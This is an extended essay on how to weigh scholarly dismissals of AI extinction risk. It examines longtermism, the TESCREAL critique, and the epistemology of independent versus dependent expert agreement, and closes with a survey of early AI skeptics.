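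Chiang spends less time on a better argument, which is about machines and doesn't depend on Silicon Valley's character. He says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a machine that proves theorems all day, and that a really intelligent machine could step back and ask whether covering the Earth in strawberries was a good idea. People who fear AI have answers to both points, chiefly that a machine might understand that humans would object and do it anyway.

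### Longtermism and its arithmetic

Émile Torres had been a longtermist and published a book defending the general idea, but turned against it in two widely read essays in 2021. The first, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs, opens with Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn's remark that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it ran out of control. Torres found this perplexing. The remark makes sense only to someone who considers human extinction categorically worse than any disaster that leaves survivors.

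The longtermist argument for doing that depends on how many people have yet to be born. Suppose that about 8 billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for 80 years and that humanity lasts another million years. Then 100 million people will be born every year, or 100 trillion in total. If each of them matters as much as someone alive today, cutting the probability of extinction by one in 100 million is worth a million lives on average, and so does as much good as a charity that is certain to save a million people from malaria.

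If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the same tiny reduction in extinction risk saves 80 lives on average, and the malaria charity saves far more. To match the charity, a project would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 8,000.

Longtermism therefore changes the choice only when the reduction in extinction risk is between one in 100 million and one in 8,000. If the reduction is larger, someone who cares only about people alive today should also choose to prevent extinction, and if it is smaller, even a longtermist should pay for malaria nets. The lower limit falls as the number of imagined future lives grows. Bostrom has pictured so many happy simulated lives that, if the joy in each were a single teardrop, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. With that many lives, a reduction in risk too small for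 anyone to estimate could outweigh any suffering in the present.

Torres's main objection is to this feature of the argument. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres accuses longtermists of "reducing morality to an abstract numbers game" and of trivializing past atrocities, because even the Holocaust can look small next to trillions of future lives. Torres fears that people who reason this way would have an excuse for the next atrocity. The second essay, *Against longtermism*, appeared in Aeon that October. In it, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

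*Remarks about longtermism*, a longtermist reply to Torres on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that the Aeon essay confuses longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism, involving simulated people and space colonies. A person can want to protect future generations without sharing that vision, though the post admits that some early and well-known longtermists overemphasized it.

Ozy Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, that hardly anyone acts on tiny probabilities. People who have changed careers because of AI mostly expect very powerful systems well before 2100. Philosophers in these circles discuss whether a minuscule chance of saving humanity could justify killing someone, but most regard that conclusion as a paradox to escape. Large funders of effective altruism (the movement that uses evidence to do the most good with the money available)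 split their giving between people alive now and people in the future. Brennan concedes that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following the arithmetic and that the subject makes everyone uncomfortable.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, and writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. In Brennan's view, a longtermist who accepted that estimate and saw no larger danger should seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one, because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more likely to kill everyone. Torres disagrees about AI and so has different priorities.

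This goes a little too far, because the philosophy matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the risk is real but minute. Brennan also ends the essay by saying that the dispute is entirely about what a utopia should look like, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is about facts. But for people who think extinction is a serious possibility in their own lifetimes, Brennan is right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. A 10 percent chance of 8 billion deaths is 800 million deaths on average, all among people who are alive now or soon will be. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the figure is still 80 million, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. This calculation doesn't include future generations or depend on any view about their moral importance.

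Torres, for example, rejects longtermism but does not think humanity is safe. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that a worldwide catastrophe is almost certain eventually unless the development of advanced technologies slows down. In the same passage, Torres says that technology is far more likely to wipe us out than to help us leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. A scholar who cites Torres's essays as grounds for thinking extinction improbable is therefore drawing a conclusion that Torres rejects.

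### The TESCREAL bundle

According to *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* in the magazine Truthdig, Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) explained it to general readers in June 2023. By then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. In 2024 Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday as "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence".

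Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many organizations were trying to build one. They read the writings of leading figures in the effort, journalists' reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, and they concluded that seven related movements drive the race:

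- Transhumanism favors using technology to enhance human beings, for example with much longer lives or new senses.
- Extropianism looks forward to settling space and creating many kinds of posthuman mind.
- Singularitarianism expects people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is nearly the same thing as extropianism.
- Rationalism is a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
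- Effective altruism is the movement to do the most good with evidence and reason.
- Longtermism gives the far future a leading place in ethics.

These descriptions follow Brennan, a critic of the acronym. Gebru and Torres give a less flattering account of what unites the seven movements. Jaiswal (2025) divides their account into four parts in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. First, the movements descend from eugenics and share many members. Second, they share an eschatology, a belief about how history ends, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Third, Gebru and Torres find in them the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists. Fourth, the movements are backed by tens of billions of dollars from a few current and former billionaires.

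Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements back to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist whose followers tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. They call this the first wave of eugenics and date its decline to the 1970s. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists had developed transhumanism, and that the other six movements grew out of it or alongside it. Second-wave thinkers say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this, citing the movements' preoccupation with IQ and members' support for Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence.

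Anita Say Chan's book *Predatory Data* (2025) also connects today's technology companies to eugenics, but through their methods of collecting data and making predictions. Data & Society, which brought Chan together with Gebru and Torres for a discussion, calls it the first book to make that connection directly.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, including for people who don't hold them or have never heard of them. They add that the language of safety protects the companies involved. A company that says it is guarding humanity's future can sound responsible while it releases unsafe products. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which describes systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power while their builders use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

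If this critique is correct, it shows a good deal about why companies want AGI, who funds it and which people it is likely to hurt. Legislators should also be wary of letting such companies define safety. But the critique provides very little evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone. People with ugly ideas about intelligence could still build a dangerous machine, and those ideas might make them more careless with it.

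### A machine without a defined task

The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications. Engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by ordinary methods because they know what it is for. An elevator has a maximum load, so an inspector can overload it and see whether the cable holds. Hospitals can compare the answers of a program that reads chest X-rays with radiologists' diagnoses.

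AGI has no specific job to be tested on. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* says that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tester using that description would have to cover most kinds of work, including nursing and tax law. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and conclude that nobody can test them adequately for safety. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead.

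The argument shows that no one can guarantee a general system is safe, but it doesn't show that such a system is unsafe. Companies do test general systems for particular dangers, as OpenAI was doing with hacking when its models got into Hugging Face. These tests can reveal dangers that testers thought to look for, but they can't rule out others, and a general system will meet situations that no tester has thought of.

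Even so, the argument is a reason to be more afraid of extinction. If companies build very capable general systems that no one can check for safety beforehand, then no one can check that these systems won't kill large numbers of people. David Krueger makes a very similar case for a moratorium. Gebru and Torres regard AGI as "an imagined system", so they instead apply the argument to the products that companies sell today as steps towards AGI, which are already unscoped and causing harm. Whether the argument also applies to extinction depends on how capable AI becomes, and we can't determine that from the history of eugenics.

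### Is it a conspiracy theory?

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They share some of the criticisms, especially of the billionaires, but say that Gebru and Torres connect people, funders and ideas as a conspiracy theorist would, and leave out the progressive wing that each of the seven philosophies has had. They also worry that the acronym makes all thinking about humanity's future look suspect. They were still making this argument in July 2025 on Bungacast's podcast *Are we living in fast times*, which also discussed what an alternative, left-wing futurism might look like.

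It is wrong to call the critique a conspiracy theory, because a conspiracy theory requires secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres rely mainly on reported donations and on what people have published under their own names. The overlaps are also real. Yudkowsky and Bostrom each fit most of the seven labels. Even Brennan, who rejects the critique as a whole, thinks it identifies something outsiders would otherwise miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, but both assume that the future is about to become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies shaping it, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on nothing, but share assumptions that become obvious when someone has to explain elections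 to a medieval peasant.

Hughes and Sennesh make a stronger case when they object to treating the bundle as a single thing. Brennan makes the same complaint about Torres, who often writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the others. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in living forever. When two people who share so many assumptions reach opposite conclusions about whether AI will kill us, those assumptions can't fully explain the fear.

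### When origins matter

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Galton also developed correlation and regression, two basic tools of statistics, partly to study how people inherit their traits. AI fairness researchers use both tools constantly, and nobody thinks a correlation in an audit of a biased algorithm is wrong because a eugenicist worked out how to calculate it.

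Knowing an idea's history can still help a reader decide where to look for mistakes. The eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that people have more or less of. If the case for superintelligence depends on the same view, and that view is wrong, then the case is flawed, and Gebru and Torres's history helps explain how the flaw arose. Cegłowski challenges this view in his inside arguments, where he doubts that intelligence is like processor speed. But the critic still has to show both that the view is wrong and that the danger depends on it. A system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but poor at everything else would have no meaningful single level of intelligence, yet it could do a lot of damage.

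The origins of a belief matter most to readers who can't judge the arguments and have to go by who believes them. As with the warnings from AI companies' staff, if someone would have held the belief anyway, because their friends did or because it gave their life a purpose, their belief is no evidence to such a reader. This is the sensible part of Cegłowski's outside view. If someone in beads comes to the door claiming to have discovered a UFO, they are probably wrong, however good their argument sounds.

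The strength of this argument depends on what believers in AI extinction risk resemble. Cegłowski compares them to a cult, and many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to consult it if a prediction of human extinction had come true. Cegłowski's talk begins with a different comparison. In 1945, physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Cegłowski calls this fear legitimate, though it was as strange as any in Bostrom's book. The physicists understood the laws involved, so they could do the calculation, and they found a margin of safety. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for AI.

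In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport offers a similar psychological explanation. He suggests that rationalists had worried about rogue AI for so long that, when suddenly anything seemed possible, they couldn't help but feel vindicated and see themselves as humanity's potential saviors. That may well describe some of them, but people who had warned of a danger for years would also feel vindicated if it turned out to be real, so the feeling is little evidence of whether they are right.

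The critics' ideas also have a history. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces what Gebru and Torres say about secular religion to theological and ideological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century, including disputes over whether Christians should expect a golden age on Earth before Christ returns. The author thinks these arguments have had a large and mostly unnoticed influence on the political left, and may be right. But even if the whole history is accurate, it does not weaken Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test a machine with no defined task.

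## The case that shared sources make the agreement count for less

Knowing where an idea came from can help show how many people worked it out for themselves. If most of the AI ethics scholars who dismiss extinction risk took their reasons from a few authors such as Bender, Gebru, Torres and Vinsel, an outsider who counts each scholar separately is counting those authors repeatedly. Shared sources wouldn't make the critiques wrong, but on this argument the thousandth scholar to accept them adds very little to the evidence the outsider already had from the first few.

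### When another opinion adds nothing

Elga, in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, uses the example of advisers who always agree with one another to explain why a second opinion is sometimes worthless. If one adviser disagrees with a person, that person has a reason to reconsider. If a second adviser also disagrees, the person has no reason to move further, because they already knew the second would think like the first. An adviser from outside the group who had reached the same opinion alone would give them a reason to move further. A new opinion should count only as far as it is independent of the opinions already considered. When two friends almost always think alike, the second friend's view still deserves a tiny amount of weight.

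The same rule applies to one person who keeps repeating a view. Elga imagines a stubborn friend who insists that it won't rain tomorrow. The friend's disagreement is a reason to doubt a forecast of rain, but hearing it five times gives no more reason for doubt than hearing it once. A few critics appear very often in the AI debate. Emily Bender, for instance, co-wrote three of the four main texts on AI hype between 2020 and 2025. Her co-authors have opinions of their own, but hers should count once, unless she was ready to change her mind during those years. In that case, her not changing it is some evidence about what she saw in the meantime.

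Thomas Kelly, whom Barnett quotes in support of the rule, says the case for Islam would be no stronger today if birthrates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in past decades. More people would believe in it, but mostly because their parents did. Likewise, the case against extinction risk would be no stronger if universities doubled the size of their AI ethics programs and all the new students adopted their teachers' view.

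Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and warned against simply siding with the larger group. A guru's thousand slavish followers add no evidence that he is right, because they would agree with him either way. Goldman pointed out that even someone who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely to follow him into an error as to the truth. The layperson needs some reason to think that a second expert would have noticed a mistake by the first, perhaps because the second ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in the first one's reasoning and found none.

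Goldman also thought it unsafe to assume that experts in the same field are independent, because they often learn from the same person. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not hold in general. Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who follows a source critically adds some support, though her objection doesn't cover followers who exercise no judgment.

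### Dependence and independence in symbols

Barnett gives the rule exact definitions. Take Beth and Chad, the two students from the logic exam who both answered p. Let b stand for "Beth answers p" and c for "Chad answers p". Chad's answer is completely dependent on Beth's if

P(c | b) = 1

An outsider who saw Chad copying from Beth and knew her answer could have predicted his with certainty. The outsider has to make this prediction without using what Chad actually wrote, since otherwise every opinion would be predictable. The result also depends on what the outsider knows, because someone who arrived too late to see the copying couldn't make the prediction.

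Chad's answer is completely independent of Beth's if both of these hold:

P(c | b and p) = P(c | p)

P(c | b and not-p) = P(c | not-p)

The first line means that if p is true, learning Beth's answer doesn't make Chad's any more or less likely. The second means the same if p is false. Any tendency for the two students to agree must then come from the truth they are both trying to find.

The definition has to mention the truth because reliable people agree a lot without influencing each other. Suppose Beth and Chad each answer five in six yes-or-no questions correctly. They disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens on at most two questions in six, so they agree on at least two thirds. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 26 times in 36, or about 72 percent of the time, and agreement at that rate is no evidence that either copied the other.

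The teacher would learn more by looking at their mistakes. If the students work independently, they will both be wrong on one question in 36. If Chad copies everything from Beth, they will both be wrong on one in six. Beth's answer alone should leave an outsider about 83 percent confident that it is right. Chad's agreement should raise that to about 96 percent if he worked independently, but leave it at 83 percent if he copied.

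Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against known outcomes, so nobody can test whether AI ethics scholars tend to make the same mistakes about it. Hundreds of them might agree because they copied one another, or because the risk is obviously negligible and each of them could see that. Nobody can tell which from the agreement alone, so anyone who wants to discount it needs evidence about how the scholars reached it.

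### Millions of people and one chicken

Barnett also describes people who can tell a chicken's sex by looking at it. Dawn watches how the chicken moves its head, while millions of other people watch its strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and everyone else judges it male.

The outsider should think that the chicken is as likely to be female as male, even though millions of people agree on one answer. Nobody misapplied a method, so one of the two methods must give the wrong answer for this chicken. The methods are equally accurate, so chickens that only the head-watcher gets wrong are as common as chickens that only the strut-watchers get wrong.

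The strut-watchers' answers would count as one even if they had never met and each had discovered the method alone, without copying, shared teachers or common reading. Anybody who knew that they used the same method could have predicted all their answers from any one of them. Dependence in Barnett's sense is about what an outsider can predict, and direct influence is only one of the things that make prediction possible.

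People sometimes misapply a method, so asking more of them helps a little. Suppose each strut-watcher misreads the strut one time in ten. One of them alone is right 82 percent of the time, usually because the method worked and they read the strut correctly, and occasionally because two errors canceled out. A large crowd can correct for the misreadings, since most of its members will read the strut correctly, but not for a chicken that struts like the other sex. The outsider's confidence should therefore never rise above 90 percent, however large the crowd.

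Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* gives a more realistic example, in which three people bet on horses for a living. Two judge the horses by their appearance on the morning of the race, and the third puts historical data through a mathematical system. All three win equally often, but the two who look at the horses tend to win and lose together. A newcomer who had already heard from one of those two would do better to ask the third bettor next.

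Mulligan's general rule works for any number of people. For each new person, the outsider should ask how likely they were to hold their opinion if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false, given everything the earlier people have said.

### The scholars as users of one method

Someone who thinks AI ethics scholars resemble the strut-watchers would first point to their shared premises. Many scholars who dismiss extinction risk apply the same two tests to a warning: whether the person giving it, or that person's employer, profits when people think AI is powerful, and whether the system in question does anything more than recombine text. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a reader who knew Vinsel's essay and Bender's papers could have predicted that critics would call his warning hype. The same reader would probably not have predicted Seymour's argument about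 thermostats, so some of the reasoning was new.

The academic literature also offers scholars few other arguments to draw on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reported that hardly any scholarly publications made a rigorous and systematic case against the position of people like Hinton and Bostrom. It named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception, and took the three arguments it examined from the popular media. If few full-length arguments exist, many scholars who reject the risk as unreal must be relying on short versions from the same essays and interviews, or on reasoning they have never published. Some may well have done such reasoning, but outsiders can't give it much weight without seeing it. The shortage matters less for scholars who object only to the framing of extinction risk or the priority it gets, since Gebru, Torres and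 others have written about both at length.

The scholars may also share similar training. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, AI ethics came together around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, and the field gives special attention to the communities that AI affects. A student who learns to ask whom a system harms and who is responsible will be good at finding bias in hiring software, but those questions may be less useful for judging whether a machine that doesn't exist yet could escape human control.

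Barnett mentions students whose teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so the whole class tends to get the same questions right and wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that every student gets the well-taught half of the exam right and has a two in three chance on each question from the badly taught half. Beth and Chad never copy, and each is right five times in six overall. When they agree, an outsider should be 93 percent confident in their answer, compared with 96 percent if their errors were independent. But if the outsider knows the question came from the badly taught half, that confidence should fall to 80 percent, which is lower than for one student's answer to an ordinary question. Similarly, the scholars' shared training should lower confidence in their agreement only slightly if forecasting extinction is like the rest of their work, but much more if their training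 covered it poorly.

Kelly borrows a real example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers distinguish statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is. Cohen noticed that almost everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford thought the distinction important, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it, and he could not believe this was an accident. Both groups had heard the arguments, but each had heard one side from teachers they knew and admired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) similarly observes that religious, political and philosophical beliefs often go with where people grew up or went to school, and suggests that agreement between people with less in common may count for more.

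Kelly adds that students who follow their teachers may be more reliable than students who make up their own minds, because the teachers may be better judges. Barnett gives a clear example. Before answering a question, Dawn looks at the answers of three reliable friends who work separately, and writes down the most popular one. She may be the most reliable of the four, but anyone who has seen her friends' answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a young scholar who reads the main critiques and adopts the field's majority view may be acting sensibly and may well be right, but their opinion adds nothing for an outsider who has read the same critiques.

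Scholars who depend on others for their opinions on one subject may still think independently about another. Barnett argues that we should assess the independence of each opinion, not of each person. In one of his examples, Chad copies Beth's answers when she is very sure of them and works out the rest himself. Similarly, a scholar could spend years on an original study of how police use facial recognition but take their opinion of superintelligence from a podcast. The outsider should give full weight to the scholar's opinion on facial recognition and hardly any to their opinion on superintelligence, however distinguished the scholar is.

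### Could an outsider have foreseen the verdict?

If an outsider can predict that someone will dismiss extinction risk from their working in AI ethics, the scholars' views may depend on one another, or the answer may be obviously right. Astronomers' agreement that the Earth goes around the Sun is also predictable, and nobody discounts it. To tell the two explanations apart, the outsider has to ask whether the scholars would have given the same answer if the truth had been different.

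When one person has persuaded another, Barnett suggests a way to judge how much their agreement counts. We compare how likely the second person was to accept the argument if it was good with how likely they were to accept it if it was bad. Suppose AI ethics scholars would accept a good argument against extinction risk 90 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time. When one of them is persuaded, the odds that the argument is good triple. If they would accept a bad one 85 percent of the time, because it blames Silicon Valley, which they already distrust, the odds rise by only about 6 percent.

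Nobody has tested how well an outsider could predict a scholar's views from knowing only that they work in AI ethics, but there is some reason to think it would not be so easy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers respond to each other's work in four ways: they confront it, ignore it, let it proceed separately, or try to connect it with their own. The outsider would have to guess which to expect. When AI ethics papers confront safety research, they tend to be dismissive and not very technical, which fits the idea that scholars pass along a verdict without rechecking it. But the papers that try to connect the two fields mostly argue that safety should include social harms and that making AI behave well is a question of values and power, which someone could believe while still fearing extinction.

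*Mind the Gap!* suggests that disagreements over risk, evidence and moral priority help explain why AI ethics and AI safety researchers do so little work together. If these disagreements lead scholars who take extinction risk seriously to move to AI safety, while those who don't stay in AI ethics, each field will become more unanimous over time without anyone changing their mind. The agreement within AI ethics would then not show that the arguments had persuaded people.

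### Independent opinions that ignore the truth

Agreement between opponents is usually stronger evidence than agreement between friends. Barnett imagines two reliable students who look for every chance to disagree, so that they never make the same mistake. When those two agree, they must be right. The AI debate has at least one unlikely pair who agree. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists both Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of large technology companies, and Nick Clegg, who was then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who doubted that existential risk deserved so much attention. Clegg probably didn't get his opinion from Gebru.

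Meta sells AI, so Clegg, as a Meta executive, had a commercial reason to play down the danger whether or not it was real. An outsider could have predicted his view without knowing anything about AI or about Gebru's view. His opinion is therefore poor evidence about whether the danger is real.

Opinions that depend on a shared source have a different defect from opinions that are insensitive to the truth. If a thousand thermometers from a thousand factories are all stuck at 20 degrees, none influences another, but none is any use. If a thousand screens are connected to one good thermometer, they depend on it completely, and together they provide one good reading. If AI ethics scholars are like the screens, their agreement should count for as much as the opinion of one well-informed person. If they are like the stuck thermometers, even the first scholar's opinion is worthless as evidence about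 extinction.

One serious argument is that these scholars are like the stuck thermometers, which give the same reading whatever the temperature. A scholar who audited a hiring program in 2026 would probably find the same bias whether or not AI was going to kill everyone in 2035. The same is true of a study of data workers' pay or of a chatbot that spreads falsehoods. Most of what the field observes would look the same in either case, so an opinion about extinction based on those observations can't help an outsider tell which case is real.

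The argument is weaker for scholars who study what AI systems can do. If dangerous AI were coming, they would expect models to become more capable over the years, and they could change their minds when that happened. Someone who dismissed extinction risk in 2021 because language models could not reason should have been less confident by the time Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. If they are exactly as confident as before, an outsider has some reason to suspect that nothing would have changed their mind. Scholars whose objection never concerned capability had no such reason to change their minds.

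People may also be unworried because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried about catastrophe. Someone who has never met the arguments for a danger will be unworried whether those arguments are good or bad. Thousands of people could be unworried for that reason without having influenced one another.

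The survey covered AI experts in general, and AI ethics scholars may know more about AI safety than most AI experts do, if only because they argue with it. People who already worry about catastrophe also have more reason to read about it, which could explain the result. The survey's author is not neutral, and warns that skepticism about AI safety could itself be catastrophic.

Complete insensitivity is an extreme assumption, and even a small departure from it matters a great deal if the scholars are independent. Suppose each scholar would dismiss extinction risk 95 percent of the time if it were negligible and 90 percent of the time if it were serious. One scholar's dismissal would multiply the odds that the risk is negligible by only about 1.06. A hundred independent dismissals would multiply them by more than 200. If the scholars depend on one another completely, the factor stays at 1.06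 however many of them there are. So critics who think the scholars are only somewhat insensitive must also argue that they depend on one another, because otherwise this many dismissals would be strong evidence that the risk is negligible.

### An older common source

Some defenders of effective altruism have looked for a common source much older than Vinsel or Bender. The most ambitious attempt is the Effective Altruism Forum post that traces Gebru and Torres's critique back to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism in the early modern period. In this account, Romantic reactionaries took up these ideas in the nineteenth century, and literary opponents of modern life carried them into the twentieth. The ideas then supposedly moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and the upheavals of 1968, and reached their present form in the environmental and anti-globalization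 campaigns of the 1990s. The author gives them an acronym with 23 components, including existentialist, therapeutic and localist, and thinks they lie behind almost every ideological challenge to AI safety from the left and from universities.

If that last claim were true, hundreds of apparently separate critics would be applying one inherited method. But the post offers little support for it. It cites no historical sources, and when a reader asked how to check the story, the author agreed that it needed citations and promised them in later posts. The author also narrowed the claim in the discussion, saying it applied to vocal critics such as Gebru and Torres, who might not know where their ideas came from, and not to everyone who finds talk of a coming superintelligence silly.

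Some of the history in the discussion is easy to confirm. Richard Price, the Nonconformist minister who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, also preached in favor of the French Revolution, and Edmund Burke wrote his *Reflections* partly to answer him. But Price believed in progress, which makes him an intellectual ancestor of the people Gebru and Torres criticize. This history doesn't show that Gebru and Torres inherited anything from Price's opponents.

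Even a complete family tree of people's ideas would be weak evidence that their views are dependent. A source from the seventeenth century has had time to influence people on every side of the AI debate, and an acronym with 23 components will fit many of them. Knowing that someone's ideas descend from such a source would hardly help an outsider predict their view of extinction risk. It would help much more to know that they learned about AI from *Stochastic Parrots* and agreed with all of it. Dependence also doesn't require a common ancestor, since the strut-watchers had none and their millions of answers still counted as one.

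## The case that these scholars reached their view separately

Most scholars compare a critique with what they already know before accepting it, and sometimes they reject it. Some doubted grand claims about AI long before Bender, Vinsel, Gebru and Torres published their critiques, and others dismiss extinction risk for reasons that none of those critiques contain. If enough scholars fit these descriptions, their agreement deserves more weight than it would if they had only repeated a few authors.

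### Followers who check

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person who relies completely on a source can still add evidence if they rely on it autonomously. This means considering whether the source is reliable, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with their own background beliefs.

Alves and Posselt illustrate this with three food analysts in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Somebody with celiac disease falls ill after eating pizza, and Catarina and Daniel each analyze a sample. Catarina finds traces of gluten, but Daniel finds none. Abigail missed the analysis, but she listens to both and sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts. In Lackey's view, Abigail's agreement adds some support to Catarina's result, because Abigail would not have accepted it if it had conflicted with what she herself knows about testing food. Someone who would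 repeat anything Catarina said adds no support, but Lackey would not call that person an expert.

Barnett agrees that people like Abigail can add evidence, but thinks his own account already explains why. On that account, an opinion counts only if an outsider could not have predicted it. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then double-checks it. If he never changes an answer after checking, an outsider can predict what he will write, so his agreement adds no evidence. Now suppose he has a 50 percent chance of catching any mistake and never changes a correct answer. Beth is right five times in six, so on 12 questions she makes two mistakes on average, and Chad catches one. They agree on the other 11 answers, and ten of those are right. An outsider should therefore be 91 percent confident in an answer they agree on, compared with 83 percent for Beth's answer alone and 96 percent if Chad had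 worked independently.

In Lackey's other version, Chad checks Beth's reliability without looking at her reasoning. Barnett replies that the value of seeing Chad copy Beth depends on what the outsider already knows. It is useful as a sign that Chad found her reliable. Once the outsider knows this, seeing him copy adds nothing, because his good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as well if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

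The philosopher David Coady makes a point similar to Lackey's, and Alves and Posselt explain his point with weather forecasts. People who always believe a certain meteorologist may be bad at predicting the weather but good at choosing meteorologists. If so, their trust is a reason to listen to that meteorologist.

Vouching for a source is less useful than checking its answer, because vouching can't make the answer more reliable than the source. If a thousand classmates vouch for Beth, an outsider can become certain that she is right five times in six, but her answer is still only 83 percent likely to be correct. Classmates who search the answer for mistakes and find none can raise that likelihood. A scholar who trusts Emily Bender because of her record in linguistics is vouching for her, and that record may be weak evidence of how well she judges extinction risk. A scholar who tests her claims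 on new models, or looks for the best argument against them, is checking her answer.

### Skeptics before 2021

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and developed it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that human skill depends on having a body and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that no set of explicit rules can capture these. Most AI programs of the time consisted of such rules. Dreyfus made fun of a 1957 forecast by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem within ten years. He was right to doubt the schedule, since no computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. But today's models learn from data, so his argument about explicit rules doesn't apply to them directly.

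Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to his doubts through his own program. ELIZA, which he described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we should not give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they can do them. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a machine might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. Someone who fears extinction could agree with all of these views.

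Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, watched people struggle with a photocopier. Its help system was built on the assumption that they were following a plan, and it could not detect when they had misunderstood. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people mostly respond to their circumstances as they go, and that a machine has access to very little of what they respond to. In later work, she questions the generic "human" in discussions of AI. Wang (2024) draws on that work in *Contesting AI Safety* to ask whom people mean by "humanity" when they speak of keeping it safe.

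Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) approached the subject from outside computing. Beginning in the 1990s, Harro van Lente and others studied how promises about new technologies attract money and attention. A bold promise wins funding, and the researchers who accept the money then have to try to fulfill the promise. Rivals join in because they are afraid of being left behind. A field can therefore grow very large before anyone knows whether the technology works. This is a good reason not to treat investment in AI as proof that superintelligence is coming, but it is no reason to expect failure, because the money and effort may produce what was promised.

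Kate Crawford, a technology scholar then at Microsoft Research, addressed existential risk most directly of these early skeptics. In June 2016, almost five years before *Stochastic Parrots*, the New York Times published her essay "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She wrote that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and called them a distraction from software that was already making inequality worse. Her examples included a program that courts used to predict crime and photo software that had labeled Black people as gorillas. She also observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who might have little else to fear from AI.

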